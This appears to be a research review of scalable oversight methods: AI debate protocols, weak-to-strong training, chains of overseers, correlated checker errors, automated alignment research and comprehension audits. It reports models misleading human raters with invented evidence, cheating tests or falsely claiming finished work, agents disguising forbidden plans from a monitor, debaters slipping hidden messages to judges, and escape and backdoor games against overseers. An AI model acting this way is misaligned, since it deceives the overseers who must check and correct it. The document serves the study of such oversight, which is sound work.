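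The researchers did not think this trick would fool a well-prepared judge, because the false argument looks so different from the true one. Their physics examples are more troubling. They believed they could construct a false argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had been studying. For comparison, they wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which the researchers considered probably unreasonable.

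In their recipe for making such arguments, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then assumes that claim is true and looks for another. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, so at least one is almost certainly false. But the dishonest debater does not know which, and its opponent may not know either.

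Obfuscation probably becomes easier as the capability gap widens. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be rightly 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert relies on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks. A superhuman system may reach its conclusions in ways that are even harder for a person to follow, so the argument it gives in the debate may have little to do with how it found the answer. Its skill at finding answers may then be little help in finding a flaw in that argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search thoroughly for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws together would make it wrong.

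### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided hidden flaws by requiring the proposer to write out its whole argument. Each step is either routine or a question that calls for human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. The challenger reads every step and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

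Neither debater has to do the impossible calculations that the 2018 theorem requires. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater's work is roughly proportional to T × log T, slightly more than reading the argument takes. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the opponent cannot hide a flaw. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have long contracts in mind, where a misplaced comma has cost companies millions of dollars. People could train a system to write such contracts by judging a few sentences from each.

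This guarantee assumes that a complete argument exists, that it is short enough to write down, and that people could confirm every step given enough time. For software, the proposer would have to document how and why each piece of the code works. A system that recognises a good design from experience may be unable to do that. The debaters must also predict how people would answer, because they use these predictions as they argue.

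A constant number of judgements can still be very large. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of the protocol in which the proposer estimates how likely a person is to say yes. They checked their main theorem about this version in Lean. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the details. If the disputed step is a matter of human judgement, the judge settles it by averaging 192 × d² × ln 100 human answers. Even for the least sensitive computations they consider, d is 150, so a single dispute would require about 20 million answers. People who write proofs like this seldom try to keep such numbers small, and anyone using the protocol in practice would have to accept much weaker certainty.

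Debate needs two systems because it treats human judgement as a black box, which people can consult but not inspect. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that one untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but his method needs a mathematically precise problem and fails when some steps are questions for a black box. Competition between two systems partly overcomes this limitation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, shows that a single prover can still be enough in some cases, such as when a computation's result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers in it were wrong.

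### Letting the second system admit uncertainty

The full argument may be too long to write out. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, returns to splitting a claim into subclaims and looking at only one of them in each round. The proposer, now called the prover, provides the subclaims. The other system, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and say whether that estimate is too high or too low.

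Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither system can tell which. Under the earlier rules, the challenger would have to guess, and would be wrong nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the main claim depends on all ten, the main claim is then false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the 90% estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the next flaw in the same way, the error in the following round is at most about one percentage point. The prover earns points in proportion to these errors, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

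An estimator could also cheat by giving a low probability to everything. The rules guard against this by comparing its estimates between rounds and checking the last one against a human judgement. An estimator that has been wrong must either contradict itself or disagree with that judgement. The stakes rise with each round, so an honest prover that exposes the error late still ends with a net gain.

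For this to work, the argument must be stable. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, whatever the pattern of errors. The July 2026 version of the paper gives the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100.

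An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and has a stable breakdown. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator can beat it on average, even when the breakdown is unstable. However, the protocol may reject a true conclusion that rests on an unstable breakdown. Most mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and leave the vaguer ones to debate.

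The estimator is supposed to need only moderately more computing than the prover, but the bound on its size includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With two subclaims this factor is 128, and with ten it is more than ten billion. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it on a question whose answer is unknown. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good.

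The guarantee holds on average, so a dishonest prover might still win on a particular question. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three other researchers found and corrected the error and joined as authors.

### How much the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate a judge could read and still reach the right verdict. They measured this in bits, single yes-or-no symbols. Their method treats a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one:

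1. The proposer writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger gives the number of one gate whose output is wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, and checks whether they match.

For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is at most 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. The researchers prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE, apart from a technical allowance for extra information fixed in advance.

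They summarise the result as showing that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is slightly optimistic, because 20 is about the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the input, and the number she needs rises slowly with the size of the circuit. But even 43 bits is very little to read.

This result again assumes, as in 2018, that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open whether such short checks are still possible with realistic debaters, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit. A bit is also much simpler than a question about fairness or safety. The theorem shows that the judge's reading time need not limit debate, but it doesn't help the judge when a flaw is hidden where neither debater can find it.

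### A limit on sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which Brown-Cohen also co-wrote, addresses this problem most directly. In its protocol, the challenger can object to the form of an argument. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. The challenger then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, using a measure equivalent to the stability number ρ. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges one small claim.

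For example, suppose the proposer claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical method, and that the method is justified if a majority do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be flawed or fail to support the method. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim, even if it knows nothing about the papers. If the proposer had claimed that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method, a single bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and the challenger could reject the argument as too sensitive.

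Suppose the debate has three levels, with each claim splitting into 99 subclaims and a ρ of 4 at every level. The full argument contains 970,299 claims at the lowest level. The protocol catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions, each needing at most one human judgement, give a 95% chance of catching it. If all 99 subclaims had to be true at every level, ρ would be 99 and the same chance would take about 2.9 million repetitions.

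The challenger only has to understand how the subclaims fit together, not solve them. An honest proposer needs more ability, because it must answer every subclaim correctly and find a breakdown with low sensitivity. Given such a proposer, the guarantee is worst-case, so it covers every question. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make their version easier to train. The prover-estimator protocol doesn't have a best strategy of this kind for each side, because its estimator may need a strategy designed for one particular opponent.

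They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the best breakdown has d levels and a sensitivity of ρ at each, the challenger and the judge together must consult human judgement, or a prediction of it, about ρ^d times to find a false subclaim reliably. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate has done. If this assumption holds, better rules will not let a judge reliably check a delicate million-step argument that is too long to check in full. Li and colleagues mention that mathematicians have got past similar limits by looking inside the black box, but they consider this implausible for human judgement, because it would mean reading the code that implements it.

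### What the experiments tested

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but training also has to find them. Irving and colleagues worried, for instance, that two systems might learn to be honest, forget how to deal with dishonesty, and then lose to an opponent that happened to start lying. Experiments can test whether training finds good strategies, but most of them handicap the judge by withholding information that the debaters have. To resemble the superhuman case, an experiment needs a judge who has all the information but lacks the ability to use it.

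Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels, and the debaters could see the whole image. Each debater argued for a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When the debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, compared with 59.4% and 48.2% when the pixels were random. The judge's main disadvantage was a lack of information, and the rules prevented the debaters from lying about a pixel.

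Two studies from 2024 used language models. In one, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for different answers and could show the judge quotations, which a program checked against the story. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, up from 48% without help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, up from 60%. Accuracy rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because greater persuasiveness could have helped the wrong side just as much. But these judges, too, lacked information, and could have found many of the answers themselves given enough time with the story.

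Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge stronger ones, both when the judge lacked information and when it lacked skill. When the judge could not see the text that a question was about, it did better with debate than when answering alone. On questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had all the information but less skill, that comparison gave mixed results. On every kind of task, debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system, which may be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate therefore seems to protect a judge against a misleading adviser more reliably than it extends the judge's abilities.

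Barnes and Christiano's physics trials are closer to the superhuman case because the difficulty lay in the reasoning, and it was in these trials that they encountered obfuscated arguments. However, the debaters were people, so the trials did not test debaters with superhuman ability.

The debate trials that Li and colleagues cited in October 2026 still dated from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Li and colleagues concluded that these trials had given some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges. They also mentioned a related method from 2025, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models for mathematics by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. Whether the newer protocols work with real language models is still largely untested. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list features of prover-estimator debate for others to try.

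### An honest verdict can come with a hidden message

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in unintended ways. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues studied a debater that wins honestly but uses its arguments to convey extra information to the judge. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer could prove that it is, while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge would then also hold a belief about the cause that no one had examined.

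In the version of doubly-efficient debate where the proposer estimates how likely a person is to say yes, the proposer can provably use its estimates to send the judge a message. All such estimates contain some random error, so the rules have to tolerate small inaccuracies. A proposer can therefore shift each estimate slightly up to convey one message or slightly down to convey another. For shifts smaller than 1/(16d), its chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the value it should have, even against an honest challenger. The leaked information grows in proportion to the number of steps until the judge could read the whole message from the transcript.

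The leak is slow if the rules are strict. With d equal to 150, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points. The amount leaked depends on the number of steps times the square of the shift, so a single yes-or-no message would take roughly six million steps, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The leak is this slow because the protocol leaves the proposer little freedom except in its estimates. A system that writes ordinary prose could probably convey much more in a single page, because it can choose which true facts to mention, in what order and in what tone.

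Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy that lets the challenger also object to a steady drift across many steps. Over a window of 10,000 steps, this check can detect a bias of about 0.007 percentage points. In their analysis, an honest proposer with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a proposer with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The check gives the judge more work and covers only this way of leaking information. A debater that varied the direction of its shifts according to a prearranged code might leave no steady drift to detect.

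### The last answer still comes from a person

All these protocols end with a human judgement, or with a model's prediction of one, and the theorems assume that judgement is correct. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never shown. In the stolen diamond example, a challenger could tell the judge that the camera is pointing at a photograph, but this helps only if the judge can confirm it, for instance with a second camera that the thief has not fooled.

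Occasional mistakes also matter more in a long debate. In an argument with three levels and a ρ of 4, a 1% error rate in the human answers at the bottom can grow to 4% at the first level, 16% at the second and 64% at the top. These are upper limits, and random errors will usually do much less damage. Errors that most people share are harder to deal with, because asking more people won't remove them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future protocols. If nearly everyone would give the same wrong answer to the final question, then under the rules a debater that predicts this answer beats one that gives the true answer.

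## Using weaker systems to train and check stronger ones

A model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes even without a debate, because developers train most models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People have so far had some success correcting for this by having AI systems do part of the judging. The systems they trust most are usually weaker than the ones they want to check, so researchers have studied how much a weak system can teach a stronger one and how long a chain of such systems could be.

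### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how ordinary training on human approval affects the people who give it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train one model to predict people's ratings, then reward another for outputs that the first scores highly.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers did not tell either group whether the work came from the model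 before or after training.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Raters' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; predicted ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

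The models hardly improved at either task, but raters approved their work more often. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that raters wrote. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model improved and misled people far less often, so the reward was mainly at fault.

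These were small models, and the raters had limited time and could only approve or reject. With more time they would presumably have caught more errors, but extra time helps less when raters miss errors because they don't understand the subject.

Later evidence comes from more capable models, but it mostly measures how often they cheat, not whether the cheating fools people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own evaluations on programming tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Bowkis and colleagues think people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but worry about harder tasks, where people can't.

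### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

OpenAI's Superalignment team wondered whether a strong model might learn the right lesson from a supervisor that is often wrong. The team had no superhuman model to test, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one. Their experiment had three steps:

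1. They trained a small model on correct answers to some task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This score is the ceiling.

A student that simply copied its supervisor would do no better than the supervisor. But a large model has already picked up a great deal from reading text, and may need only a hint about which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student outperforms its supervisor, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered:

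performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6, or 60%, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. Recovery would be 0% if the student scored 60% and 100% if it scored 80%.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The stronger student models nearly always outperformed their weaker supervisors, though by widely varying amounts.

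| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even across very wide gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% across narrow gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
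| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 percentage points more |

Results were weakest on the last task, which is the one closest to alignment because developers use such predictions to train a model's behaviour. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques.

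Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to match the faulty labels. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language questions, but the researchers could identify the peak only by using the correct answers.

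Nobody can calculate the gap recovered on a task where people don't know the right answers, because they can't determine the student's score or the ceiling. A high figure also shows little about which errors remain. The student in the example still gets 28 answers in 100 wrong. If its task were to spot dangerous plans, its developers would need to know whether it had misjudged the worst ones.

### Why people might make worse supervisors than small models

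Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results could be too optimistic. The first is that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because it will have read so much of what they write. It could easily learn to give its supervisor's answer, like the human simulator in the stolen diamond example. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often. That trend may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

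The second is that the students had probably seen people discuss many of these tasks in the text they learned from, so the supervisor only had to bring out knowledge that people had already put into words. A superhuman model may acquire abilities that no person has demonstrated, for instance by practising against a program that scores its attempts, and those abilities might be harder for a supervisor to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this on a small scale with an image model that had learned without any labels. The model still did considerably better than the older, weaker model that supervised it, so a student's ability to outperform its supervisor does not depend entirely on having seen the task before.

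Researchers outside OpenAI have since found a similar effect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors got 79.2% of answers right, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. By these averages, the students closed about 46% of the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling models. All the models were small, and the largest had about 9 billion weights.

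They attribute part of the improvement to the student's existing knowledge, as Burns and colleagues had proposed, and part to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. On questions that the supervisor got right and even the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. Students also gained more when their supervisors made different mistakes from theirs. A supervisor that is weaker at nearly everything has less new knowledge to pass on, so this second source of improvement may shrink as the capability gap widens.

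*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical upper and lower bounds on a student's errors in classification tasks. The bounds depend on how accurate the supervisor is on new examples and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They also suggest stopping training before the student fits the supervisor's labels too closely. So developers still need a reasonably good supervisor, even when the student is strong.

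### Chains of overseers

If small gaps in capability are easier to bridge than large ones, people could check a system slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Each system would look for evidence that the next is safe, so it would not need a general proof of its successor's soundness, which Löb's theorem makes hard to obtain.

Burns and colleagues tried training this way, using two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. The method clearly helped with chess puzzles, where simple training had failed when the gap between supervisor and student was wide. It helped only slightly with language questions in early trials, and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

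A chain also gives errors more chances to enter. Suppose each check has a 90% chance of succeeding, provided that every earlier one did. The chance that five in a row succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If any check passes an unsafe system, that system becomes the overseer for the next step. Shorter steps make each check more reliable but require more checks, so the best number of steps is somewhere between very few and very many.

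Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out how to find it. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and rate both players with Elo scores, which chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((system's score − overseer's score) / 400))

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance. If it is 400 points behind, its chance is about 9%.

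Engels and colleagues give each model a score for general ability and separate scores for how well it plays each side of a game. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off, and they fit this pattern to the results of real games. For every n from 1 to 20, they divide the gap between the first overseer and the final system into n equal steps and multiply together the overseer's chances of winning at each step.

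Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability. In the game, an overseer has a 600-point advantage against a system of equal general ability. Each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side.

| Number of steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
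| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 400 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 550 | 96% | 44% |

Five or six steps are best here, and they make success almost seven times as likely as a single check does, but the chain still fails more than a third of the time. A chain helps only if the task of checking gives the overseer an advantage against an equally capable system. Without that advantage in this game, the overseer's chance of success at each step would always be below 50%, and adding steps would only make overall success less likely.

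Engels and colleagues tested language models against each other in four games. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points weaker in general capability, and the rates were low in most of the games even with the best number of oversight steps for each.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
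| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. It is more useful to compare how performance changed with ability. In debate, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because more capable attackers more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

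These percentages are not forecasts for real AI systems. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and in Wargames a third model narrated the escape, which is much easier to describe than to carry out. The researchers also tested only single steps and calculated the results for a chain, so they don't show whether one failure would make the next more likely. The general scores came from a website where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, and Wen and colleagues' study shows that people can prefer incorrect answers.

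The method clarifies what a developer would need to measure. Engels and colleagues point out that developers may have to repeat it for each new generation of systems. If oversight had a 10% chance of failing permanently each time, the chance that people had lost control would reach 50% after about six and a half generations, or a little over three years if a new generation arrived every six months.

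### Checkers with the same blind spots

Developers could use several overseers at each step. If each misses a dangerous system 10% of the time and their misses are unrelated, two of them together miss only 1%. Five steps would then all succeed about 95% of the time, compared with 59% for single overseers. That success rate falls to about 77% if the second overseer misses half of what the first misses, and to 59% if it misses all of it.

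Goel and colleagues found reason to expect overlap. They compared 130 language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree just because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement they would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is. By that measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

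Models also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model). Across nine judges, similarity predicted higher marks even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models.

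The study covers models from 2025 and earlier and questions with fixed answers, and the correlations it found may have other causes. It does not show that two overseers would miss the same dangerous plan. Still, given its results, it is unsafe to multiply the overseers' error rates as if their errors were independent. Choosing overseers from different companies may help less than people expect, and the best available overseers may be the most alike.

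The Singapore Consensus notes that AI systems used as overseers are themselves unverified, so an overseer may also be unsafe. People can check the first overseer directly if it is weak enough, but their confidence in each later one depends on the one before it.

### Giving the research itself to AI

By 2026, AI systems could do some of the work that OpenAI had planned for its automated alignment researcher. That August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described an experiment at Anthropic. Jiaxin Wen had led the study of misled raters, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

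The experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce the problem in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted the model for scoring. The agents could read one another's results, and they repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

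The scoring made shortcuts difficult. A method scored zero unless it improved the model on every one of three to five different tests, and it could not noticeably damage the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a further test hidden from the agents, and the gains mostly carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests was important.

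The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, and this difference may matter more in practice than who had the best idea.

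One trial came closer to having a weaker system align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a standard index. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% in an automated audit, while the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. That is impressive for a solution that used only about 2,400 training examples. But the capability gap was very small, people had chosen the ten problems, and the audit covered only those problems.

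The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that had to approve it. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% would exclude any cheating it missed because of a blind spot it shared with the agents. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or pick out favourable runs.

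### Research errors that nobody notices

Chen and colleagues chose problems where a test decides whether a fix works. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, had argued in May that much of the research needed for superintelligence has no such test. They set aside the possibility that AIs doing the research will sabotage it, and argue that even honest AIs could lead people to trust a dangerous system.

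The argument starts from the claim that such a research programme would have to estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, or pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Developers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it real opportunities to cause harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the new system. They have no known correct answers to check that judgement against, and experts may disagree about it or all be wrong.

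Human researchers make such mistakes as well. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected them, and the mistake did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because the event that exposes an overconfident estimate could be the catastrophe itself.

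They give several reasons to expect mistakes by AI researchers to be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those that they miss, as happened with Wen and colleagues' raters.
- AI systems can make mistakes that would not occur to a person. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the system under test that it is being tested.
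- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are likely to coincide.
- They produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

Shared errors matter most when someone combines evidence from several studies. Suppose ten studies each find no sign of scheming, and each would have missed a scheming system 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the scheming, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, around half a million times higher. The combined estimate can be badly wrong even if each study, taken alone, is sound and states its uncertainty correctly.

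Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. Developers could train automated researchers on questions with checkable answers and hope that good judgement carries over to questions without them, which is a form of weak-to-strong generalisation. Or they could break hard judgements into parts that people can assess, as debate does, though existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

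This argument concerns research that AI systems have mostly not yet done, and it doesn't establish how often serious errors would go undetected. People who expect small failures to come first could reply that these failures will expose bad research early. That reply works for research on flattery or leaked secrets, where users would soon notice a bad fix. It is weaker for research on scheming, because a system that schemes well would cause no small failures to learn from.

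The two papers largely agree on what is safe to automate. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why their own task was comparatively safe. They say that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that failures nobody has yet thought to test for are a further problem. The August experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can reduce known faults quickly and cheaply, but it offers little support for letting AI decide whether a new system is safe.

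### Making people explain the work

The volume of AI research may overwhelm human reviewers well before the research becomes too difficult for people to understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Anthropic's definition of leading has a person supervise and approve the results, but does not require that person to understand them.

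People may also lose understanding they don't use. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they were not much faster on average.

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test whether people still understand the research they approve. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it, as in a doctoral thesis defense. They must answer without help from AI. No single person has to know everything, but each important aspect needs someone on the team who understands it.

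The standard varies with the subject. The team needs to understand thoroughly how the work was designed, how it behaves and how they carried it out, and to know its findings well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme at a leading AI company that makes people's understanding a condition for continuing. They expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers check their work more carefully. They cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions relied less blindly on automation.

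Because auditors examine only a sample, they are much better at finding widespread ignorance than a single bad piece of work. If a team doesn't understand one in five of its contributions, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If it doesn't understand one in 1,000, the chance is 1%. Auditors can improve on this by choosing the most important work, if they can tell which work that is.

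A team can also pass an audit while misunderstanding the work. The agents in Anthropic's experiment wrote a clear explanation of every method, which would help a team prepare for an audit. But Wen and colleagues' raters often became more confident in wrong answers when a model argued well for them. A team could learn a clear but mistaken explanation from the system that did the work, and an auditor who had read the same explanation might accept it. A memorised explanation would be less help in answering questions about what would happen if some part of the work were different.

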